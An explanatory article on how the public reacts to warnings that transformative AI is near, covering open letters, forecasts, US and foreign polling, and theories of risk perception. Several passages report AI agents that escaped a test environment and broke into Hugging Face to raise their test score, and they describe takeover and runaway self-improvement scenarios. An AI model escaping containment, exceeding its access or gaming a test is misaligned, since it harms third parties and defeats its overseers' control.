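# How the public responds to warnings that transformative AI is coming soon

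## What is being claimed, by whom, and how responses are measured

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Since the mid-2010s, and far more often since 2023, researchers, company heads and campaigners have told the public that such AI may be coming, in some cases within a few years, and that it could do enormous harm or even end human life. Citizens have to judge a danger that nobody has experienced, relying on experts who disagree with one another. Pollsters, psychologists and political scientists study whether people believe the warnings, how much they worry, what they want governments to do, and whether any of this leads them to act.

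### Terms

Some surveys use "transformative AI" more narrowly, to mean AI that can do most human jobs, so two pollsters may use the same words to ask about different things. Superintelligence is a stronger notion, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. AI could transform a society well before reaching that level.

A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive. Careful forecasters spread their probabilities over many years. The single year in a headline is usually the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that this level of AI will have arrived.

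An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Public debate tends to cover only extinction, but a permanent worldwide dictatorship would also count, even if everyone survived.

### Powerful, soon, dangerous

Warnings about AI often combine the claims that it will be very powerful, that it will arrive soon, and that it will be dangerous. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made all three claims in a January 2026 essay. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that humanity is "about to be handed almost unimaginable power" and warned of civilisation-scale damage unless people intervene quickly and well.

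Plenty of informed people accept one of these claims while doubting another. Heidy Khlaaf, a researcher at the AI Now Institute who used to work on safety at OpenAI, thinks that using AI to operate nuclear systems could cause catastrophic failures. But she also complains that people often discuss human extinction without quantifiable evidence, according to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian summary of interviews in the magazine WIRED. The danger she describes comes from unreliable AI and doesn't require AI to become much more powerful. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, a well-known sceptic about AI's effect on productivity, told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that AI will probably displace 10 percent of jobs within a decade. That would be a serious disruption fairly soon, but the forecast doesn't involve superintelligence.

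People can also believe that powerful AI is coming soon and look forward to it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and also called for slower progress. So when survey respondents agree that "AI is a threat to humanity", we can't tell from that answer alone which of these claims they accept, or whether they are thinking of a rogue superintelligence or a faulty reactor.

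### The main warnings, 2015 to 2026

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the first of the well-known open letters about AI. The signers, who included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many AI researchers, asked for more research on making AI robust and beneficial. They did not name a year when transformative AI would arrive or ask anyone to stop building AI.

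In March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the same institute asked for much more in a new letter. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter gave no date for the arrival of dangerous AI. Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an online reference entry, notes that critics questioned whether anyone could enforce the pause and that some signatories later distanced themselves from the letter's framing.

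Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published the Statement on AI Risk. The one-sentence statement places the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. It proposes no policy and does not say when the risk might arrive. In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which also lists extinction among the possible results of losing control of AI. They wanted companies to let staff raise such concerns without retaliation, and they also gave no date for the risk.

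*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence follows around the end of that year. In one ending AI wipes out humanity, and in the other a slowdown prevents this. They offered the story as a forecast and an invitation to debate, with no list of demands. The year in the title was easy for the public to remember, although Kokotajlo's own median estimate was somewhat later.

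People who issued warnings after July 2026 repeatedly cited an incident in which AI agents escaped a closed test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills, and they broke in to try to score higher on the test. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei called the economic damage minimal.

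A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development, should that become necessary. Nolan (2026) stresses in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down now. They mainly feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. According to the letter, the companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", which is about the closest it comes to giving a date.

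*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the commentator Zvi, reproduces a count of 1,095 signatories from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on the day of publication, about 4 percent of the staff those companies had on LinkedIn. The signatories did not agree on much beyond the text. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* cites one from Google, Danny Sawyer, who thinks that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but signed because having a plan is better than panicking. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, found the wording evasive. He thought the public would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of tests, while some signatories meant the end of humanity. Zvi agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but thinks the ambiguity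 was deliberate and right, because fewer people would have signed a blunter letter.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out. Readers of the Associated Press report that appeared as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) met a weaker claim, that *some* of those working on AI believe it could threaten human life by then. Coxon wanted AI companies to coordinate and suggested that a temporary pause on improving models might be necessary, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

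Coxon gave more dates in the days that followed, which IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* collects. He told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and told WIRED that his colleagues saw the next year or two as "crunch time". He also told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), said Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills everyone "within the next decade" above 10 percent. That period runs to 2036, six years later than Coxon's earlier date of the end of this decade.

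Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* came out the same month. He asked for outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each leading AI company, agreed safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a smaller catastrophe than Coxon's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly agreed that pacing is needed, The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Pacing is a separate proposal from pausing. Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers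 much about alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November essay on principles for legislation, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

In October 2026, 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international oversight body and for potentially dangerous models to be isolated from outside networks during tests, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026). Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who did not sign, said the escapes that prompted the letter were engineering failures and not evidence of an existential threat. In November, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, announced that "superintelligence is arriving" and that the next year would be very important, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The article also cites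 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's view that the US Congress has "maybe a year" to act.

The mass letters of 2015, 2023 and July 2026 contain no year of arrival. The years come from individuals and small groups, namely Kokotajlo and his co-authors, Coxon, Amodei and Wang. This is very likely the trade-off that Zvi describes, since people who share a worry but disagree about timing can sign only a text that leaves the timing out. Hundreds of prominent people have therefore jointly endorsed the claim that AI could be catastrophic, but not the claim that it will arrive by 2030.

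### How far forecasters disagree

The short timelines in the warnings of autumn 2026 are not settled. Coxon feared that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. In July 2026, Acemoglu expected AI to displace one job in ten over the next decade, which fits badly with machines outdoing people in nearly every field by 2030. Our World in Data considers it plausible that transformative AI could arrive in our lifetimes or those of our children, which covers anything from a few years to most of a century. Some insiders decline to name a date. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI and signed the July letter, wrote in a comment that Zvi reproduces that he did not know "whether or when" a slowdown might be necessary.

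This spread exists partly because these people have different events in mind (a loss of control, lost jobs, a transformed society). They also disagree on substance, including how dangerous AI is. Common Dreams cites Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. In his comments on the July letter, Soares describes experts as split between those who put the chance of civilisation being destroyed at 2 to 20 percent and those who put it at 90 percent or more. Hinton's figure is one person's judgement, and Soares was giving his impression of a debate, so neither carries the weight of a survey result.

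The same person can also hold a late median forecast and give an early warning. A forecaster whose median date is 2045 may still assign a 10% chance to 2029, and may think that is enough to justify a warning. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was describing a possibility when he wrote, in support of the July letter, that many experts consider runaway self-improvement "plausible within the next two years". So was Coxon when he used the word "could". Zvi writes in *AI #195* that if trends continue and nobody slows down, superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, but also might not. Research would need to test whether audiences notice the "might not".

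### Polls, repeated polls and survey experiments

A poll questions a sample of people once and, if the sample is representative, shows roughly what share of the population would give each answer that week. For 1,000 people chosen at random and a result near 50 percent, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031). That margin covers random sampling error but not the effects of wording, which can matter a great deal on a subject this unfamiliar. Our World in Data points out that people first heard of machines with human-like abilities in the cinema, so respondents asked about "superintelligence" may well have a film in mind.

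Pollsters can measure change by asking new samples the same questions at intervals. The margin of error on a change is wider than on a single result, about 4.4 points for two polls of 1,000 people, so a three-point rise in worry may be only sampling error. Even a large rise doesn't show why opinion changed. Between late July and mid-September 2026, the public learned of the Hugging Face breach, the employees' letter, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. A pollster who found more worry in October than in June could not tell which of these was responsible, or whether the cause was something else, such as layoffs. Some pollsters interview the same people each time, which shows who changed their mind but still not why.

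Researchers use survey experiments to answer questions of cause. They randomly assign respondents to groups, give each group a different text, and then ask everyone the same questions. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike in every other respect, so the difference between their average answers estimates the text's effect. To test the effect of a near date, for example, a researcher could tell half the sample that experts expect transformative AI around 2030 and the other half that they expect it around 2060, with every other word identical. If only the 2030 text also mentioned extinction, nobody could tell whether the date or the mention of extinction caused a difference in answers. It helps to ask afterwards when participants themselves expect the technology. If the two groups give nearly the same answer, the text didn't shift their sense of the timing, and finding no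 effect on worry proves little about timing.

Experiments also have weaknesses. Participants read the text because it is part of the survey, usually answer within minutes, and often see no opposing argument. The effect may be gone in a week. The comparison group may also have heard the warning already. Fortune put the reach of Coxon's posts at more than 100 million people overnight (Mint reported 125 million views, but one person can account for several). After those posts, some people assigned to read no warning will already have read one, which shrinks the measured effect.

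### Five kinds of response

Researchers can measure at least five different things, and reports on public opinion often run them together:

- Belief is what a person takes to be true, for instance that AI able to do most jobs will exist by 2035.
- Worry is how anxious or afraid the person feels about it.
- A policy preference is what the person wants done, such as a pause, a licensing system or nothing.
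- Salience is how much the issue weighs against others. Pollsters often measure it by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country, without offering a list.
- Action is what the person does: writes to a legislator, gives money, joins a protest, changes a vote.

Any of these can change without the others. Someone may believe that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 and be delighted. Someone else may tell a pollster that governments should pause AI, having never thought about it before, and then vote based on food prices. Action is the hardest to measure, because most surveys record only what people say they would do, which commits them to nothing. Some researchers get round this by giving participants a real petition to sign or real money to keep or donate. The figure of 100 million people who saw Coxon's posts does not fit under any of the five headings, because it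 measures only exposure and not what those people thought, felt or did next.

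## What people expect and fear, according to polls

In a September 2026 poll, 63 percent of American adults saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI might destroy humanity, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). This includes 17 percent who thought it "almost certain", 20 percent who saw a "significant" risk and 26 percent who saw a moderate one. The London firm Public First ran the poll for Politico, a US political news outlet, questioning 2,064 adults online over three days. It began on 13 September, five days after Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic.

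Most of the 2,051 adults YouGov surveyed for CBS News from 16 to 18 September worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also describes optimism about scientific advances. Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults for Reuters in the four days to 20 September, and 73 percent thought AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society (Reuters, *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*, 2026). From 24 to 28 September, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development. Sixty-four percent said it was too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*).

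In Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 38 percent of adults were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Ipsos questioned 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post from 9 to 13 October. Of these, 57 percent called AI bad for society and 42 percent called it good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

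### How many expect extinction

Most of the 63 percent who see a risk in Politico's poll probably expect humanity to survive. Someone who puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 percent could still call the risk moderate, given what is at stake. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent would fit under "moderate" or "significant". The poll's labels have no numbers attached, so one respondent may use "moderate" to mean 1 percent and another 40 percent. Only the 17 percent of respondents who chose "almost certain" clearly expect AI to destroy humanity.

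An estimate of risk also doesn't measure fear. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) goes further than Politico's numbers support, because a person can rate a danger as moderate without feeling terrified.

Other pollsters' questions about extinction vary in how sure respondents must be to agree. Lakshya Jain of the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, before the Hugging Face breach. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. In the October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 33 percent saw a "high risk" of human extinction. The table lists the 2026 results in order.

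| What respondents said about AI | When | Who | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that it could threaten human survival | Published 30 September | US adults | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| At least a moderate risk that it destroys humanity | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | 63% | Anadolu Agency |
| At least a significant risk that it destroys humanity | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | 37% | Anadolu Agency |
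| A high risk of human extinction | 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | 33% | The Pulse of NH |
| Human extinction is likely | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | 27% | Jain |
| Almost certain to destroy humanity | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | 17% | Anadolu Agency |

The share falls from nearly three quarters to about a sixth as the wording gets stronger, though the samples and dates also differ. Still, three pollsters who asked for a fairly strong belief got 37, 33 and 27 percent, which are close results for such different questions. This suggests that between a quarter and just over a third of Americans regard extinction through AI as a serious prospect.

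Extinction ranked last among the risks in the October poll. In that poll, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 percent of it eliminating many jobs, 62 percent of people losing the ability to make decisions without it, and 54 percent of rising economic inequality. Only 34 percent saw a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier, and 13 percent saw a big chance of it creating many new jobs. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose between two dangers, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own. The Quinnipiac poll came two months after the public learned that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face.

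Chapman University's annual survey of American fears found something similar before the summer's events. NORC interviewed 1,221 adults online for it in April 2026, and 51.9 percent were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process. This fear ranked third, behind corrupt officials and a new world war, according to Stoxos' *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* (2026), a Greek report on the survey. The fear that AI would hurt the economy ranked seventh, at 49.7 percent. These rankings made headlines, but they could easily change with another sample. The fear that a loved one will fall seriously ill stood at 51.8 percent, 0.1 points below the fear about AI and politics, and the survey's margin of error is 3.79 points.

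### Slow down, pause or stop

Pollsters also asked what AI companies should do, and the results depend heavily on which answers they offered. Politico offered two substantive choices: 48 percent of respondents said AI is already "good enough" and developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 percent said development should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 22 percent of Politico's respondents didn't know.

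In a Quinnipiac poll that offered four choices, 30 percent of respondents wanted companies to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Less than a quarter chose one of the other two options or had no opinion.

Politico's question has no answer for people who want AI companies to slow down but not halt. They have to decide whether a pause or business as usual is closer to their view, or say they don't know. When pollsters offer "slow down" as an option, it becomes the most popular answer, and support for a halt is much lower. A journalist could fairly summarize a September poll by writing that half of Americans want a pause, that only three in ten want to stop, or that 77 percent want to slow down or stop. CBS News concluded that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, which is also the position of Quinnipiac's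 largest group.

The number of options probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 48 and 30 percent. To choose a pause in Politico's poll, a respondent had to accept that today's AI is good enough, and someone hoping for a cure for a disease may not agree. Quinnipiac's option covered only powerful systems and had an end point. Only a survey experiment could separate the effects of these differences.

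Many pollsters ask whether AI is moving too fast, which is easier to agree with than a proposal to slow it down. In late September, 64 percent of AP-NORC's sample said "too fast". A week earlier, 55 percent of Reuters' sample said that slowing AI down would be a good thing, and 13 percent said it would be bad. The nine-point difference is in the direction one would expect, but it is only suggestive because the two polls had different samples and questions.

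Most respondents favour caution when pollsters ask them to weigh it against faster AI development or a lead over other countries. In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, 8 in 10 favoured careful development and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. In a September 2026 Ipsos poll for Reuters, 73 percent said safe and responsible development mattered more, and 23 percent said a lead over other countries did. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent favoured requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development".

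The usual objection to slowing down, that a rival country will get ahead, does not persuade most Americans when a pollster mentions it. But respondents aren't told how large the lost lead would be or what a rival would do with it. Other questions barely involve a trade-off. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) describes an Axios Harris poll in which 77 percent wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress, and 23 percent wanted fast progress despite errors. The low support for fast progress is unsurprising because the question paired it with errors.

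Poll results also depend on which kind of AI a question asks about. In late October, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. A voter can hold that view and still be happy for companies to keep improving chatbots.

### What has moved and what has not

Comparing results from different pollsters is a poor way to find a trend. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who held that view in February 2026 at 63 percent. In April, Public First put it at 44 percent, according to Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026). Between 9 and 11 May, YouGov put it at 71 percent. Opinion is very unlikely to have fallen by 19 points and then risen by 27 in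 three months, so differences in the pollsters' questions and samples must account for most of the variation.

In February, 63 percent of Pew's respondents said AI was moving too quickly, and in September, 64 percent of AP-NORC's did. These results are compatible with a rise, a fall or no change in that view. In Pew's poll, 16 percent said they were not sure, so 75 percent of those with an opinion said "too quickly" (63 ÷ 84). AP-NORC's published answers leave almost nobody undecided, and some people who would have told Pew they were unsure may have told AP-NORC that the pace was about right.

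Unease about AI is much older than the warnings of 2026. In June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults through YouGov and published the results in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). More than 8 in 10 agreed that AI and robots need careful management. When asked about the long-run effect of machines that outperform people at almost all economically relevant tasks, 12 percent chose the worst answer, "extremely bad", which mentioned possible human extinction. In August 2023, a few months after company heads first warned of extinction, 72 percent of voters in another YouGov survey wanted to slow AI development and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours more caution, commissioned that survey, which is described in Vox's *What normal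 Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*.

Pollsters who repeated their own questions give firmer evidence. In December 2025 Fox News found 63 percent of registered voters extremely or very worried about AI, 7 points more than two years earlier. In April 2025, *Quinnipiac Poll* (Barron, 2025) found that 44 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, while 38 percent thought it would do more good. By September 2026 the figures were 53 and 34 percent, a clear rise in pessimism.

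Quinnipiac describes the September result as little changed from its poll of 30 March 2026, so nearly all of the rise came before the Hugging Face breach and the warnings that followed it. Opinion barely moved afterwards, even though 69 percent of the Reuters sample had followed reports of AI companies calling for slower development.

Reuters reported a "new high" in its September poll, when 39 percent said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 percent in August and the most since Ipsos first asked in March. Sampling error alone could have produced the 3-point rise, and half of the respondents gave neither a positive nor a negative verdict. Three weeks later, Ipsos asked for ABC News and the Washington Post whether AI is good or bad for society. Almost everyone picked a side, and 57 percent said "bad". The change of question could easily account for the whole difference between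 39 and 57 percent, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that public confidence collapsed.

These results don't rule out an effect from the September warnings. Quinnipiac's repeated question is about daily life, and Reuters' is about the effect AI is having now. Someone could come to believe that AI might cause human extinction in 2030 without changing their answer to either. YouGov has repeated a question about AI ending humanity, and concern rose sharply among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but polls three years apart can't show what changed in one month. To measure the warnings' effect, pollsters would have needed to ask the same extinction question before and after them, for example in June and October 2026.

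### When people think it will arrive

The autumn results above don't include a year for the danger, so they don't show whether people accept the short timelines in the warnings. Surveys with questions about dates produced sharply conflicting results.

In 2023 the Sentience Institute, a research nonprofit, ran its AIMS survey (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience) in the United States. The median respondent expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in two years, sooner than almost any expert would have predicted at the time. AGI usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. In a 2025 study, only 28.4 percent of respondents expected AGI at all, and those who did typically placed it more than 20 years away.

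Differences between the surveys probably explain the change in results better than a sharp rise in public scepticism over two years. Such a rise is hard to reconcile with a Quinnipiac finding, reported in TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*, that 51 percent of Americans think AI is developing faster than they expected.

Survey estimates of when AGI will arrive may differ partly because some researchers first ask whether people expect it at all. People who think AGI will never come can't give a number of years. If researchers leave them out, the median describes only those who named a date. If researchers count "never" as the latest possible answer, a sample in which 28.4 percent expect AGI has a median of "never". This can't fully explain the difference, because even the people in the 2025 study who expected AGI said it was more than 20 years away,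 ten times the AIMS median.

The term itself probably matters more. Few people outside the field had heard of AGI in 2023, and a respondent who had just seen ChatGPT write an essay might well have thought general intelligence was nearly here. Someone who pictures a machine able to do any job, including a plumber's, will give a much later date. But a stricter definition doesn't reliably produce late dates. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked about machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, and their median respondent gave a 54 percent chance of such machines by 2028.

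Zhang and Dafoe asked for probabilities, and psychologists have found that people often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea. The median of 54 percent could therefore reflect considered forecasts, or many guesses near the middle of the scale. AIMS respondents gave a number of years, which has no such midpoint, but people who have never thought about a subject tend to answer questions like that with small round numbers.

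The samples may also differ, since people who volunteer for online surveys are likely to have come across AI tools earlier than people who don't. But differences in sampling could not plausibly move the median from two years to more than twenty. Most people probably have no settled forecast for AGI, and their answers depend largely on how the question is asked. Neither survey is good evidence that the public believes in short timelines or that it rejects them.

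### Party, age and use of AI

Democrats and Republicans feared AI about equally in 2023, but liberals have since become more worried than conservatives. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports an August 2023 YouGov survey in which 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. When YouGov repeated the question in 2026, the share had risen to 61 percent among liberals and was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44 percent.

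In other polls from 2026, Democrats were more worried than Republicans. In the October poll, 40 percent of Democrats, 34 percent of independents and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov (2026) reported that at the end of May, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that the figures were 76 and 54 percent in AP-NORC's poll four months later. The gap grew from 5 points to 22, though different pollsters ran the two polls. President Trump had meanwhile called the warnings a hoax and rejected calls to slow down. Republican voters may have followed his lead, but these polls can't show whether they did.

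Politico's poll looks more bipartisan. Seventeen percent of Trump voters and the same share of Harris voters thought AI almost certain to destroy humanity, though more Harris voters (26 percent) than Trump voters (17 percent) saw a "significant" risk. Harris voters backed a pause by 58 to 28 percent, while Trump voters split 44 to 40. Thirteen percent of Harris voters and 16 percent of Trump voters said they didn't know, compared with 22 percent of the whole sample, so Americans who voted for neither candidate must have been much less sure.

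Polls conflict on whether younger or older adults are more worried about AI. AP-NORC found that 70 percent of adults under 30 said "too fast", compared with 60 percent of those aged 60 and over. In the October poll, 65 percent of under-30s called AI bad for society, compared with 53 percent of people aged 40 and above. Yet at the end of May YouGov had found that 28 percent of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18 percent of older adults. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* reports that 79 percent of those 65 and over think AI is advancing too quickly, the highest share of any age group. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 91 percent of baby boomers preferred the slower approach, compared with 74 percent of Generation Z and 63 percent of millennials.

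Perhaps young Americans turned against AI during 2026. Fox News had already recorded a 13-point rise in worry among voters under 30 by December 2025, about twice the rise among all voters. Sampling methods could also explain why the polls differ. YouGov draws its samples from people who sign up to take surveys, whereas AP-NORC and the Ipsos panel behind the October poll recruit people at random, and young people who sign up for online surveys may be unusually comfortable with technology. Small subgroups also make the estimates less precise. If AP-NORC had 400 respondents in each age group, the margin of error on the difference between them would be between 6 and 7 points, so a measured gap of 10 points probably reflects a real difference, but that difference might be small.

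People who use AI are less afraid of it. In the Chapman survey, 46 percent of weekly users feared that AI would harm the political process, compared with 55 percent of people who never use it. David Brancaccio, who covered the survey in Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), couldn't tell from the data whether familiarity with AI makes people trust it or technology enthusiasts are simply optimists.

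Americans became more pessimistic about AI as more of them tried it, which counts against the simple idea that familiarity reduces fear. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who had never used AI tools fell from 33 to 27 percent, according to a release by Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), and the share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose over roughly the same period. People did not feel better informed by the end of it, since the share who thought they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI went from 47 to 45 percent, according to the trend tables of Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

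Expectations also differ by income. In the April 2025 poll, 59 percent of those earning under $50,000 expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 60 percent of respondents with higher incomes expected more good than harm. Both groups may be right, if some people lose their jobs to AI and others become more productive.

### Outside the United States

Almost everything above comes from one country. In Russia, the research company Russian Field and the science site Naked Science surveyed 1,800 adults online from 3 to 6 November 2026, asking whether fears that AI could escape human control are justified or exaggerated. Eighteen percent said the fears were definitely justified, 41 percent said they were rather justified, 31 percent called them exaggerated and 10 percent had no answer, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери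 контроля над ИИ* (2026). The newspaper gives the total who called the fears justified as "over 60 percent", but the two figures add up to 59.

The Russian figure of 59 percent and Quinnipiac's 73 percent don't show that Russians worry less, because the polls asked different questions. Russian Field asked whether a fear is reasonable, which a person can accept without sharing the fear. The fears themselves also differ, since losing control of AI need not end in extinction. Age groups are easier to compare because they answered the same survey. Forty-nine percent of Russians aged 18 to 29 thought the fears justified, and the share rose with each age group to 68 percent of those over 60. In the American polls of September and October, young people were more negative than their elders, so whatever turned young Americans against AI does not seem to have had the same effect in Russia.

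The best recent comparison across countries is a Pew survey that put the same questions to people in 25 countries in spring 2025. Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned or more excited. In the median country, 34 percent were more concerned, 42 percent were equally concerned and excited, and 16 percent were more excited. About half of American adults were more concerned than excited, among the highest shares in the survey, compared with only 16 percent in South Korea. The survey is older than the alarms of 2026 and did not ask about catastrophe, but such a wide gap between two rich countries where many people use AI is a good reason not to treat American polls as a guide to the rest of the world.

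## How people judge a technological risk they have not experienced

Nobody has lived through a catastrophe caused by superintelligence, yet most people will tell a pollster how likely they think one is. Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, was similarly unfamiliar twenty years ago. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) reports that about 80 percent of Americans surveyed in December 2006 had heard little or nothing about the technology, but 90 percent had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. The researchers had told respondents to skip any question they were unsure about, so people were not answering just because they had to.

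People who hear about a danger like this notice a few of its features and react to them emotionally. They recall whatever examples come to mind and perhaps guess how fast the danger is approaching. Then they find out what friends, journalists and people they respect think of it, and form a view.

### Dread and the unknown

Risk analysts usually multiply the probability of an event by the harm it would do. By that measure, a one in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000 lives is as bad as the certain loss of one life. Most people judge risks differently. Since the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic has studied what else they take into account, and he reviewed the results in *Perception of risk* (1987).

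Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on a list of qualities, such as whether exposure is voluntary, whether an accident would kill many people at once and whether scientists understand the danger. The qualities fell into two main groups whose ratings rose and fell together. Slovic called the first group dread. Hazards score high on it if they seem catastrophic, fatal, frightening, hard to control and imposed on people against their will. The second group, the unknown, covers hazards that are new, invisible, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by science. People rated nuclear power at or near the extreme on all the undesirable qualities. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but people found them familiar and much less dreadful. In these early studies, people's overall judgements of risk closely tracked their ratings of dread and of how likely a mishap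 was to be fatal.

Risk ratings do not always fall into just these two groups. *Public health crisis as a stress test* reports on how Americans saw COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Ratings of catastrophic impact, fatality and dread still grouped together, as did ratings of how little the public and scientists know. But for two of the four subjects, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third group. That distinction could matter for AI, because people may feel that AI is being forced on them without expecting it to kill anyone.

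A warning that superintelligence could wipe out humanity describes a danger near the top of both of Slovic's scales. Everyone would die, nobody could opt out, and leading researchers disagree about how likely it is. A chatbot that helps with homework is near the bottom, because people choose to use it and can see what it does.

In October 2026, Americans ranked extinction last among the risks of AI, well behind hacking and job losses. This result is hard to explain with Slovic's account, because if dread drove the answers, extinction should have come first. Respondents probably took "high risk" to mean "likely", and people can dread an event they think is improbable. Dread predicts how strongly people react to a danger better than it predicts how likely they think the danger is.

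### Feelings about risk and benefit

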